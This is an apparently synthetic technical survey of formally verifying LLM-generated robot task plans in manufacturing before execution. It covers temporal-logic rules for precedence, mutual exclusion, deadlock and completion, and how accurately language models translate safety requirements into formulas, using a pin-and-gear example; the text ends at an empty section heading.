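# Formal verification of language-model task plans before robots execute them in manufacturing

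## Why robot plans written by a language model are checked before they run

A robot cell is a bounded workspace in a factory that contains one or more robots with their fixtures, parts and safeguards. When several robots share a cell, someone must decide which robot does which task, and in what order. Engineers have traditionally set the order by hand, but research groups now also use large language models, which are programs that learn from large quantities of text and generate text. The language model produces a task plan, which lists the tasks and the constraints on their order. In formal verification, a separate program checks this plan before any robot moves. It builds a mathematical model of the plan and searches every execution that the mathematical model allows for one that breaks a stated safety rule.

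### Product changes and the agents that handle them

A fixed sequence suits a factory that makes the same thing for years. Xia (2026) writes in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, that when products, machines or surroundings change, engineers have to reconfigure the system by hand, and the expertise they need is scattered and expensive.

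*Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that bend, glue and rivet aircraft skin panels. The adhesive degrades with time, so riveting has to happen within a certain period after gluing. Welded parts have to cool before grinding. If an urgent order moves one panel ahead of the others, the rest of the schedule has to change without breaking these timing limits. Mathematical scheduling models for such lines exist, but they take specialist knowledge to write and need frequent adjustment as production changes.

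Before language models, manufacturing researchers tried to make control software more flexible by dividing it into agents. A product agent is a program that manages the processing steps for making one product. Resource agents execute those steps. Each resource agent represents one robot or machine and holds a model of what that machine can physically do. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) note that these agents rely on task models defined in advance, so an engineer is still needed when a product is one that nobody foresaw.

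Their group, at Pennsylvania State University, therefore puts a language model inside the product agent. The model takes a product request in ordinary English and a list of what each robot can do, and returns a list of tasks in a set format. Each entry gives the task's name, its function (such as picking up a part or moving while loaded), the part, the robot, and the task's predecessors, which are the tasks that must finish before it can start. The assignment of each task to a robot or machine is called the task allocation.

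The order of steps matters more in a factory than in the household settings where much of the earlier research on language models and robots took place. In *IMR-LLM*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast factory work with making a sandwich, where a cook can slice the vegetables before frying the patty or do both at once. Factory operations follow stricter sequences, and robots must also share machines that can serve only one robot at a time.

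### A pin, a gear and one assembly board

A small example, adapted from the simplest scenario of Lim and colleagues, will serve throughout. Robot A picks up a pin, moves it to an assembly board and places it. Robot B does the same with a gear, on the same board. Two safety rules apply:

- **Ordering rule:** robot B may start moving the gear only after robot A has finished moving the pin.
- **Placing rule:** only one robot may place a part on the board at a time.

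Suppose the language model returns this plan.

| Task | Robot | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Pick pin | A | none |
| Move pin | A | Pick pin |
| Place pin | A | Move pin |
| Pick gear | B | none |
| Move gear | B | Pick gear |
| Place gear | B | Move gear |

The plan does not make any of robot B's tasks wait for robot A's. Robot B can set off with the gear while robot A is still picking up the pin, and both can reach the board and start placing their parts at the same time. An engineer who reviewed each robot's tasks separately would miss this problem, because each robot is able to do its tasks and their order works. The two robots also run in parallel, which is normally what a production planner wants, so the plan looks sensible.

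*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Innopolis University in which language models directed twenty simulated mobile robots. In three of 13 runs, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that already had a carrier. Both assignments were valid under the plan format, and all three runs still completed their tasks, so anyone who judged the plans by their outcome would have missed the fault.

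### Traces, automata and specifications

A trace is one possible sequence of task starts and completions, from the first event to the last. The pin-and-gear plan has six tasks, so each of its traces contains twelve events, six per robot. Each robot's own six events come in a fixed order. What the plan leaves open is how the two rows of events interleave, and if no two events fall at exactly the same instant, the number of ways is

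12! / (6! × 6!) = 924.

Of these 924 traces, 662 break the ordering rule. Another 132 satisfy it but have both robots placing at once. Only the remaining 130, about one in seven of the total, are safe, even though the written plan looked correct.

An automaton, which is a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them, makes it possible to reason about all 924 sequences without listing them. Here, each state records how many events each robot has completed, from zero to six, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 states. Each transition is labelled with the event that leads from one state to the next. Every path from the starting state to the state in which both robots have finished is one trace. An automaton that contains every trace a plan permits is called the plan model.

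A program checks the plan against the specification, which is a set of formal rules. The example has two such rules. A rule is formal if it is precise enough for a program to decide whether any given trace obeys it. "Keep the robots from getting in each other's way" is not formal until someone states which events must not overlap.

### How formal verification differs from other checks

Testing a plan by running it produces one trace per run, and runs on the same equipment tend to be similar. If robot A is the faster of the two, a hundred test runs may all be safe, but the gear could still leave too early when robot A's gripper slips and has to try again. Simulation avoids putting the hardware at risk and can include the shapes and paths of the arms, but one simulated run with one set of task durations still produces only one trace.

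A format check establishes only that a plan has the right fields with the right kinds of values. The duplicate pickups at Innopolis would pass such a check. Even checks that go beyond format can be narrow. One test case from Tuzov and colleagues checks that a plan names the required robots and the right number of separate destinations, but does not check the requested coordinates.

Asking a second language model whether the plan is safe takes little effort and will catch some mistakes, but its answer, like the plan, is language-model output with no guarantee of being right. Tuzov and colleagues contrast their approach with ProgPrompt, an earlier system in which a language model assessed whether a condition held during simulated execution. Their checks are explicit conditions in ordinary code, which always give the same answer for the same input.

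Formal verification covers all 924 traces of the example, including those that would occur once a year. If any trace breaks a rule, the checker can return it as a counterexample that shows how the violation happens. A sound checker never passes a plan model that violates the specification. This guarantee applies to the model and the rules as written. It does not establish whether the real cell behaves like the model, which remains a large question.

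### How well current models plan

Language models have improved enough at planning that it is reasonable to ask whether their plans still need checking. Around 2023, the usual finding was that they could not plan. PlanBench, a test suite from that period, has since become easy. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, on four PlanBench task sets.

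The best evidence that language models can plan well comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 360 new tasks, many of them far harder than PlanBench's, in eight domains from an international planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The strongest conventional planning program solved 234 with half an hour per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5, a few generations older, solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

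The study's setting differed from a robot cell because the models received each task already written in a formal planning language, and the study left out temporal planning, in which actions take time and overlap. Although theirs is the study most favourable to language-model planning, Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through a validation program and discarded those that failed, because a language model does not guarantee a valid plan. Their check was simpler than the one a robot cell needs, since each plan was a single sequence of actions with no interleavings to consider.

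Results are more uneven on tasks with durations and shared resources. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) gave 13 models 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English and had them write complete schedules without tools. One family of problems, job-shop scheduling, combines the same two kinds of rule as the pin-and-gear example: operations follow a fixed order, and each machine serves one operation at a time. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 96 to 100 per cent of these problems, depending on difficulty. It solved only 4 per cent of the hardest project-scheduling problems, where activities draw on several limited resources at once, and 56 per cent of all problems. No other model reached 30 per cent overall. For five of the weaker models, listing the same constraints in a different order changed how often they broke them by more than chance would explain.

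Language models also make more planning errors as tasks get longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, tested smaller models on everyday tasks with parallel steps. As the tasks grew from 5 actions to 100, the share of correct plans fell from 96 to 5 per cent. The measure is strict, because a valid plan that takes longer than necessary counts as wrong. When the same models only wrote down the actions, durations and order relations, and a conventional scheduling program did the rest, 83 per cent of plans were still correct at 100 actions. The models had therefore described most of the tasks correctly, and most of their errors came from working out the schedule.

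Su and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 50 tasks adapted from real production lines. They tested three existing methods and their variants, all of which leave the ordering of operations to the language model. On complex tasks, with up to seven robots, these succeeded in 0 to 24 per cent of cases, while Su and colleagues' own method succeeded in 68 per cent. In their method, the model orders only the operations on each workpiece, and a program handles the competition for robots and machines. When they had the model list all the dependencies between operations itself, success fell to 36 per cent. The model seems to struggle most with the links between different robots' work, which are missing from the pin-and-gear plan.

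Language models can also make mistakes when the equipment changes. In *MRBench*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the smallest team of robot arms that could do a job in a simulated workcell. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, existing methods chose correctly in 89 to 97 per cent of scenes in the reference set-up. This fell to 69 to 75 per cent when one arm was swapped for a different type, and to 53 to 59 per cent when a passive object such as a chute could replace an arm. A factory would want a flexible planner to handle these kinds of situations.

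Stronger models than any of these were available by December 2026, and these percentages will become outdated. But the argument for checking plans does not depend heavily on them. If a model gets 99 plans in 100 right, the wrong one still has the same format and reads as fluently as the others, and an operator cannot tell from the average which plan it is. Giving a model the rules does not guarantee that it will follow them. In the Penn State case study, GPT-5 had the safety rules in plain English and still wrote plans that broke some of them.

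### What factories allow today

Language models that plan the movements of real robots are used mostly in research cells. An expert spent about 15 minutes describing the scene by hand, and Su and colleagues checked the result in simulation before running a plan on three real arms that moved workpieces onto conveyor belts. Xia's prototypes in Stuttgart link language models to production equipment through digital twins, which are software replicas that stay synchronized with the physical system. Xia lists as one of their limits that they still need human intervention in safety-critical conditions.

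In ordinary production, AI agents mostly advise. The trade publication TechTarget describes industrial agents as tools that recommend actions, route work and coordinate people, and says their use in production remains limited. In announcing its Intelligence Center X software, Siemens (2026) also describes agents that work alongside people. According to Siemens's own figure, a Brazilian glassmaker resolved production issues 85 per cent faster. Other agents help engineers write software. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) studies four robot programmers at AKE Technologies, a small automation firm, who solved tasks with and without such help.

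In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI agents in software development. Seven of the companies used nothing more advanced than assistants in production, and output still had to pass human review. Compilers and test suites catch many coding errors before they have any effect, but a robot arm has no such safeguard. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that without reliable verification before execution, agents' errors can damage equipment or disrupt production.

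Vendors' announcements go further than current practice. At the SPS 2026 trade fair, Siemens promoted "goal-based automation", in which a manufacturer states what it wants and AI works out the steps. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* reports that the showcase, a robot that unpacks incoming goods at the company's electronics factory in Erlangen, is still under development. Automation World's *Siemens Integrates Agentic AI Into Additive Manufacturing To Enable Adaptive Production* reports the same of an adaptive cell for 3D-printed parts at that site. Siemens is also developing agents that schedule production, and it intends to check their schedules with digital twins before release (Daws, 2026, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*). Of these plans, this is the closest to checking a robot's task plan before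 it runs.

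## Precedence, resource conflict, collision and deadlock defined

The two rules for the pin-and-gear cell are still in English. A program can check them only as formulas, and a small difference in a formula can change how many of the plan's 924 traces pass.

### Formulas about order and time

Lim and colleagues write their safety rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. The original linear version describes sequences that never end, such as the behaviour of a server that runs indefinitely, while LTLf describes finite sequences, such as task plans.

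An LTLf formula is true or false of a single trace. The trace consists of instants, with one at the start before anything has happened and then one for each event. At every instant certain basic statements are true, such as "robot A finishes moving the pin" or "robot A is placing the pin". A formula combines these statements using the ordinary signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), together with operators that relate one instant to others:

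| Formula | When it is true of a trace |
|---|---|
| F x | x holds at some instant, which may be the last |
| G x | x holds at every instant |
| x U y | y holds at some instant, and x holds at every instant before that |
| x W y | x U y is true, or x holds at every instant |

F, G, U and W stand for "finally", "globally", "until" and "weak until". The table gives F, G and U as De Giacomo and Vardi define them in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), and W as Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues define it in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024). A plan satisfies a rule only if the rule's formula is true of every trace the plan permits.

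### Precedence

A precedence constraint is a rule that one task must happen before another. Lim and colleagues write it as

¬B U A

For the ordering rule in the example, A is "robot A finishes moving the pin" and B is "robot B starts moving the gear". A trace satisfies the formula if A happens at some instant and B does not happen at any earlier instant. Once A has happened, robot B may start immediately, later or never.

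The formula ¬B U A is stricter than the English rule because it requires A to happen at some instant. Suppose robot A's gripper jams before it can move the pin, and robot B correctly stays where it is. Most people would say neither robot has broken the ordering rule, but ¬B U A is false because A never happens. The weak version, ¬B W A, is true because B never happens.

Chiariello and colleagues give the weak version as the definition of precedence in Declare, a set of ready-made rule patterns for describing business processes. If every execution of the pin-and-gear plan runs to its end, the weak and strong versions give the same result, because robot A moves the pin in all 924 traces. The choice matters when an execution can stop early. If the strong rule fails, an engineer still has to find out whether robot B was too early or robot A never finished, and these faults have different remedies.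 The specification is clearer if it expresses the prohibition with W and states separately that the robots must finish the work.

People often confuse the two versions. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to put formulas into English. Half of a class of 57 students read U as W, as did 9 of 11 students from a later class and 2 of 29 researchers who already knew the logic. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found one case of the same mistake among respondents recruited through a specialist symposium on LTLf. Even De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of U swaps its two sides, although their formal definition is correct.

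The formula also covers only the first time that A happens. Suppose the cell builds ten assemblies in a row and every pin has the same label. Moving the first pin satisfies ¬B U A, after which robot B could move all ten gears before robot A touches the second pin. Declare has a pattern for this, called alternate precedence:

(¬B W A) ∧ G (B → Xw (¬B W A))

Here Xw means "at the next instant, if there is one". The rule restarts each time B happens, so robot B has to wait for another A. An engineer could instead give every task its own identifier, as Lim and colleagues do, and write one precedence rule per assembly.

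### Starting and finishing

"The pin moves before the gear" could also mean that robot A starts before robot B. A in the formula would then stand for "robot A starts moving the pin", and robot B could start a second later, while the pin was still on its way to the board.

Of the 924 traces, 462 satisfy this version, but only 262 of those satisfy the stricter version, which requires robot A to have finished its move. In the other 200 of the 462, robot B sets off with the gear while robot A is still moving the pin. Robot B's departure is its third event. The stricter version allows it once robot A has completed four events, and the looser version once robot A has completed three. All 200 traces therefore pass through the same transition in the plan model, where robot B departs when robot A has completed exactly three events and has started its move but not finished it.

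Within a plan, Lim and colleagues use the stricter sense, since a task in their model can start only when all its predecessors have finished. Their safety rules can be less clear. One example of their system's feedback includes the rule "MCP_MOVE must occur before SG_MOVE", where MCP is the pin and SG the gear. The rule does not specify whether the pin's move has to start first or finish first. In the accompanying trace, the gear's move starts before the pin's, which would break the rule in either sense.

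Some rules need to relate two conditions that last for some time, rather than require one task to finish before another starts. If a fume extractor has to run while a robot applies glue, the rule should be G (gluing → extractor running). Waiting for the extractor to finish would defeat the purpose, and requiring only that it has started would allow someone to switch it off during gluing.

### Mutual exclusion

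Mutual exclusion is a rule that two activities must never be in progress at the same time. Lim and colleagues write it as

G ¬(C ∧ D)

This means that C and D are never true at the same time. If C is "robot A starts placing the pin" and D is "robot B starts placing the gear", all 924 traces satisfy the placing rule, including those it should reject because both arms are working on the board together.

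They pass because the model allows only one event at a time. Chiariello and colleagues call this common simplification the Declare assumption, and *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) also assumes that exactly one symbol occurs at each instant. The two start events therefore can't coincide in any plan. Since the rule cannot fail, a pass provides no information about the plan.

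C and D must be conditions that hold over a period of time. For example, "robot A is placing the pin" is true from the start of the task until it finishes. In the plan model, robot A is placing the pin when it has completed exactly five of its six events, and robot B is placing the gear when it has completed exactly five of its own six. The rule therefore forbids only one of the 49 states, in which both robots have completed five events, but 504 of the 924 traces pass through that state.

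Lim and colleagues explain the formula as preventing two events from occurring simultaneously. Taken literally, this would produce the rule that no plan can violate. Their checking algorithm instead evaluates C and D in the state that each event leads to, and a state can record that both robots are busy placing parts. An engineer can guard against writing a rule that never fails by testing each new rule on a plan known to be bad. For example, if the original pin-and-gear plan passes the placing rule, the formula is wrong.

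### Resource conflict and collision

A resource conflict occurs when two tasks need the same robot, tool, fixture or zone at the same time, but it can serve only one of them. Engineers can forbid this with one mutual-exclusion formula for each pair of tasks that need the resource, so four tasks that share a fixture need six formulas.

A claim often lasts longer than a task. Robot B's gripper is full from when it picks up the gear until it places the gear, including any pauses between its three tasks. A fixture stays occupied after the robot that loaded it has moved away. If C means "robot A is loading the fixture", it becomes false when the loading ends, and another robot could then try to load the full fixture without breaking the rule. C should mean "robot A's part is in the fixture", which stays true until a later task removes the part.

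A collision is contact between two bodies, such as an arm and a part that another arm is carrying. A resource conflict can occur without a collision. For example, if a plan assigns one gripper to two parts at once, the robot may simply be unable to do the second task. Two arms with their own grippers and fixtures can also collide when there is no resource conflict. The task plan does not contain the shape or path of either arm, so a formula about the plan's tasks cannot directly describe contact between the arms.

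*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records precedence, exclusive resources and spatial interference as separate types of link between tasks. Even when two tasks have no such link, the system checks resource claims and access to the space before letting them run at the same time. Tang and colleagues state that these checks do not replace continuous collision avoidance.

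### Shared zones

At task level, a plan model can treat collision avoidance as a mutual exclusion rule instead of a geometric problem. An engineer marks out a shared zone, such as the space above the assembly board, and treats it as a resource that only one robot may hold at a time. If each robot keeps its entire arm outside the zone except while holding it, the arms cannot collide there.

The rule also does not depend on how fast the robots move. O'Donnell and Lozano-Perez (1989), in *Deadlock-free and collision-free coordination of two robot manipulators*, worked on a similar problem with two arms. The paths were known in advance, but the time each segment would take could vary significantly, so they added explicit coordination commands to the paths instead of requiring the arms to keep to a timetable.

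In the example, a zone is too coarse. The plan has no event for an arm entering the space above the board, so a cautious engineer would reserve the zone from the start of each move until the end of placing. This leaves only 28 of the 130 traces that satisfy both original rules. In all 28, robot B cannot set off with the gear until robot A has placed the pin, even though robot B would be far from the board for most of its journey. Splitting each move into two tasks, with a waiting point just outside the zone, would recover much of the lost time.

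Because the plan has no task for withdrawing an arm, "place pin" must count as finished only when robot A has released the pin and pulled back. Otherwise, the claim could end and robot B could enter the zone while robot A's arm was still there.

A zone can also miss a contact. Suppose robot B is at the waiting point with the gear while robot A holds the zone. To reach the far corner of the board, robot A must bend its arm so that its elbow swings backwards, out of the zone and into the gear. The trace still satisfies every rule, because only robot A has claimed the zone throughout. A program needs the shapes and paths of the arms to find this contact.

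### Deadlock

A deadlock is a state in which work remains but no task can start. Mutual exclusion can cause one because it makes robots wait for each other.

Suppose two robots each have to drill a long rail that must be clamped at both ends. The cell has two fixtures, and each can hold one end of one rail. Robot A clamps its rail in fixture 1 and then in fixture 2. Robot B uses fixture 2 first and then fixture 1. Each robot drills its rail after clamping both ends and then removes it, which frees both fixtures.

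If robot A clamps one end of its rail in fixture 1 and robot B clamps one end of its rail in fixture 2, neither can continue, because each needs the fixture the other is using. No fixture ever holds two parts, so the mutual exclusion rules are satisfied. If each robot's work counts as three events (clamping one end, clamping the other, and removing the drilled rail), only four executions are possible. In two of them, one robot finishes before the other begins. In the other two, both robots are stuck after two events.

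The plan's list of predecessors does not show this problem. Lim and colleagues require the predecessor links to form a directed acyclic graph, so no chain of links can lead from a task back to itself. This rules out plans in which two tasks are each other's predecessors. But in the rail example, no task assigned to one robot has a predecessor among the other robot's tasks. The circular wait appears only when the model also includes the fixtures and which robot holds each one.

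### Completion as a separate requirement

A weakness of rules that forbid things is that robots can satisfy them by doing nothing. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) describes a safety property as a guarantee that "bad things" never happen, and gives "always not P" as the typical formula. A trace in which both robots stand still satisfies the placing rule, because neither robot is ever placing a part. It also satisfies the weak ordering rule, because robot B never sets off.

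This trace violates the strong ordering rule, ¬B U A, because robot A never moves the pin. But the strong rule does not ensure that the task is completed. If robot A carries the pin to the board and both robots then stop permanently, the resulting trace satisfies both the strong rule and the placing rule, although the board is still empty.

Standing still can be reasonable. When no proposed action passes verification, Tang and colleagues' system makes no new commitment in that decision cycle. They state that their guarantee does not cover eventual completion of the mission.

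A misspelt label can have a similar effect. If the rule refers to "place gear" but the plan calls the task "put gear", D is never true and the placing rule passes. In the strong ordering rule, a misspelt A makes the formula false for every trace, so someone will notice. But a misspelt B makes the formula true whenever robot A moves the pin, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

Language models produce such empty passes when they write formal models themselves. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to turn 100 descriptions of systems into TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. A formal verification program passed 30 of the 300 results. Nine of those 30 never left their starting state. For another nine, the only property checked was that variables held the right types of values, which was true by construction. Only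 12, or 4 per cent of the 300, involved a system that changed state and a rule about its behaviour. Stronger models are now available, but the program would pass an empty specification from any author.

The checker in that experiment also searched for deadlocks, which Bisharat and colleagues define as states with no successor. The nine motionless specifications still passed. A state that leads only back to itself has a successor, so it is not a deadlock under this definition.

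The pin-and-gear cell therefore needs a third rule, such as

F (pin on board) ∧ F (gear on board)

The rule requires each part to reach the board before the trace ends. It should come from the product request, because a plan can be incomplete. If the language model left out "place gear", the robots could finish every task in the plan without a deadlock and still not build the product. A rule of the form G (task starts → F task finishes) would not catch the omission, because it is true of a task that never starts.

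The completion rule can detect a deadlock only if the checker treats a stuck execution as a trace that has ended. The algorithm published by Lim and colleagues tests the end of a trace only in states where the whole plan has finished, and it has no separate test for deadlock. If their model also included robots waiting for fixtures, an execution like the one with the two rails could get stuck without the algorithm reporting it.

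## Turning hazards and written safety rules into formulas

Someone who already knew the purpose of each rule wrote the formulas for the pin-and-gear cell. In practice, a rule starts as a hazard, a potential source of harm that somebody notices and describes in English. If translating that description into a formula changes its meaning, the checker will still search every trace, and a pass won't reveal the error.

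In Lim and colleagues' system, a person who knows the cell writes the safety rules in English. A language model breaks each rule into fields, the system builds a formula from them, and an expert confirms that the formula has the intended meaning. Lim and colleagues assume that the expert's check succeeds and do not test it.

### From hazard to formula

Suppose an engineer notices that the two arms cross paths on the way to the board, so robot B could strike robot A with the gear. The engineer writes the ordering rule that robot B may start moving the gear only after robot A has finished moving the pin. This rule is narrower than the hazard because it does not cover robot A's return from the board, or a second trip if robot A drops the pin and must fetch another. The translator receives only the written rule, so no later step can restore the missing cases.

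The language model then fills in the fields. Lim and colleagues use five fields for each event and also record the rule's type, which here is ordering.

| Field | Event that must come first | Event that must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Process | assembly | assembly |
| Product | pin | gear |
| Resource | robot A | robot B |
| Event | finish moving | start moving |
| Context | to the board | to the board |

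In their published example, the event field contains only an action name, "pick_part". If the pin's entry were just "move", it would omit "finished", and the formula could then accept the 200 traces in which robot B starts moving while robot A is still moving.

The resource field can cause a different problem, because the language model also decides which robot does which task. If it assigns the pin to robot B and the gear to robot A, neither event in the table ever happens. As with misspelt labels, the rule's weak form then passes every trace and its strong form fails every trace, so the rule no longer tests anything. If the hazard is the same whichever robot carries the part, the engineer should leave the resource field open.

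In the third step, the translator selects the pattern for the rule type, here ¬B U A, and inserts the two events. This step is nearly mechanical, but a translator that swaps the events produces ¬A U B, which requires the gear to leave before the pin arrives.

### Wrong formulas that look right

A swapped pair of letters is fairly easy to spot. Errors with if-then are harder to see. The ordering rule can also be written with two conditions that stay true once they become true. Let P be "the pin has arrived at the board" and Q be "the gear has set off". The correct formula is

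G (Q → P)

The formula requires that whenever the gear has set off, the pin has already arrived. Of the plan's 924 traces, 262 satisfy it, the same ones that satisfy ¬B U A.

An engineer might describe the rule as "after the pin arrives, the gear sets off", and a translator that follows the order of the words would write

G (P → F Q)

This formula has the same shape as the usual translation of "every request is eventually granted", but all 924 traces satisfy it because the gear eventually sets off in every one. An if-then restricts only the cases in which its first part is true, so the formula places no restriction on the gear before the pin arrives, which is the only time the rule matters. Removing the F makes the result worse, because G (P → Q) is true of exactly the 662 traces that break the ordering rule and false for the 262 that obey it.

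An even smaller mistake, leaving out the G, can also break the placing rule. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model made this mistake when it translated "p and q should not be both true" as ¬(p ∧ q). A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first instant of a trace, before either robot has moved. If the placing rule is written this way, all 924 traces pass, including the 504 in which both robots place parts at once.

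### How accurately models translate

Real models often make the if-then mistake. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, translate 15 requirements from seven software specification documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2.

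The models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 5 of 30 attempts were correct, and four of the six models never got it right. In a typical wrong answer, GPT-5 mini wrote that if automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is permitted. This formula contains all the right terms, but when either condition holds, its if-part is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system blocks the override.

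Length and apparent difficulty poorly predicted which requirements the models would fail to translate. The researchers had rated one requirement hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, but the models translated it correctly in all 30 attempts because its wording follows the structure of a formula. The models succeeded in only 8 of 30 attempts on a short sentence about a phone call in which only the caller may talk and everyone else may only listen. They tended to keep one half of the rule and drop the other.

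*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. When asked directly for a formula, GPT-4o got 43.8 per cent right and DeepSeek-V3 got 34.8 per cent. GPT-4o nevertheless identified 98.5 per cent of the elementary statements that the formulas needed, so its errors came mostly from combining them.

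One of GPT-4o's mistakes concerned the word "unless". While the spacecraft uses two inertial navigation modules, its attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o treated the two exceptions as extra conditions in the if-part. Two annotators had translated each requirement independently, and a senior engineer had reviewed the result. Their formula uses "until", so the averaging has to continue from the moment both modules are in use until one of the exceptions occurs. This formula is also questionable, because with the strong "until" operator (U), a flight on which neither exception ever occurs would violate it, even though the English sentence doesn't require either to happen.

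Ma and colleagues raised accuracy to 88.4 per cent with the same GPT-4o by having it only break the requirement into a tree of conditions and relations. A program with fixed rules then turns the tree into a formula. When they removed the tree and had the model write the formula itself, accuracy fell to 65.2 per cent.

Results for the same model can differ widely between studies. GPT-5.2 performed best in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, but in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) it got about 48 per cent of translations wrong, even with twenty worked examples in the prompt. Most of the results in *SCP-NL2TL* are for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds time intervals and measured quantities. The grading was also stricter, because Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that fitted the requirement, while Wang and colleagues required equivalence to one reference formula. In Wang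 and colleagues' benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so some of the supposed errors must be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

None of these studies used rules for robot cells. Rules like "the pin before the gear" are short and regular, so they are probably among the easier ones to translate. On academic benchmarks of short sentences, Ma and colleagues' method matched the reference about 95 per cent of the time. Factory rules with exceptions, such as "except during maintenance", are harder, and the models handled exceptions worst. All the models named here have successors, which may do better.

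### Catching a wrong formula

The simplest safeguard is a grammar that lets a model write only valid formulas, though these may still misstate the requirement. Andresel and colleagues tested small models on 70 requirements. With Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, putting the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it during generation raised the share of valid formulas from 51 to 86 per cent, but the share of correct ones fell from 31 to 27 per cent. Showing the models similar requirements with their formulas helped much more, and changing a stored example changed how a model interpreted ambiguous sentences. A factory could use such examples to set its own conventions, for example that "after" always means after the earlier task has finished.

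*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate instructions into formulas without generating text. A small classifier answers multiple-choice questions about an instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always valid, but a wrong answer gives it the wrong meaning. The version with a fixed list of questions can express only rules that fit its patterns, so the researchers also built a slower version for nested rules.

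A consistency check determines whether any trace can satisfy all the rules at once. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three deliberately conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The system misread the second as "no request is ever made". It still reported a conflict, because the third requirement happened to contradict the misreading. Without the third requirement, the check would have found no conflict and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

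Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, tested such checks by rejecting formulas that were malformed, impossible to satisfy or true of every conceivable trace. This caught 28.4 per cent of their own system's translation errors. Of 100 missed errors they examined, 41 had operators applied to the wrong part of the sentence and 28 confused similar operators, such as U and W. Their system, a small specialised model, matched the reference formula only 27.8 per cent of the time. The older general-purpose models they compared it with (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) matched it 13 to 15 per cent of the time with five examples.

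Both wrong formulas for the pin-and-gear cell would pass these checks. Neither is trivially true in general, because some possible trace violates G (P → F Q) and another violates ¬(p ∧ q), but both are trivial for this plan. Testing them on a known bad plan would expose both at once.

Another approach is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original rule. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for the back-translation and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Given one right and one wrong translation, this method rated the wrong one as more suspicious about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It can miss an error because ¬(p ∧ q), for example, comes back in English as "p and q are not both true", which is almost word for word the sentence that the model mistranslated.

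They also had the translator repeat each translation five times and compared the answers. Disagreement was a useful warning, since 77.8 per cent of the inconsistent translations were wrong, but 37.5 per cent of the consistent ones were wrong too. A model that mistranslates "except" will usually make the same mistake each time. Combining the two signals raised the 63 per cent to 71 per cent.

Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide when the system should refuse a request and return no formula. They set the threshold using examples with known answers, so that wrong formulas the system accepts stay below a chosen share of all requests. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system accepted about 35 per cent of requests in signal temporal logic. Because the total includes refused requests, almost 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the limit. For LTL,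 where the error rate was above 50 per cent, the system refused every request at that limit.

The limit also holds only if new requests resemble the examples used to set it. When the researchers set the threshold using requests of one difficulty and tested it on requests of another, wrong acceptances reached 15 per cent. The filter they had added for unfamiliar requests made no difference in that case.

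### What expert review can miss

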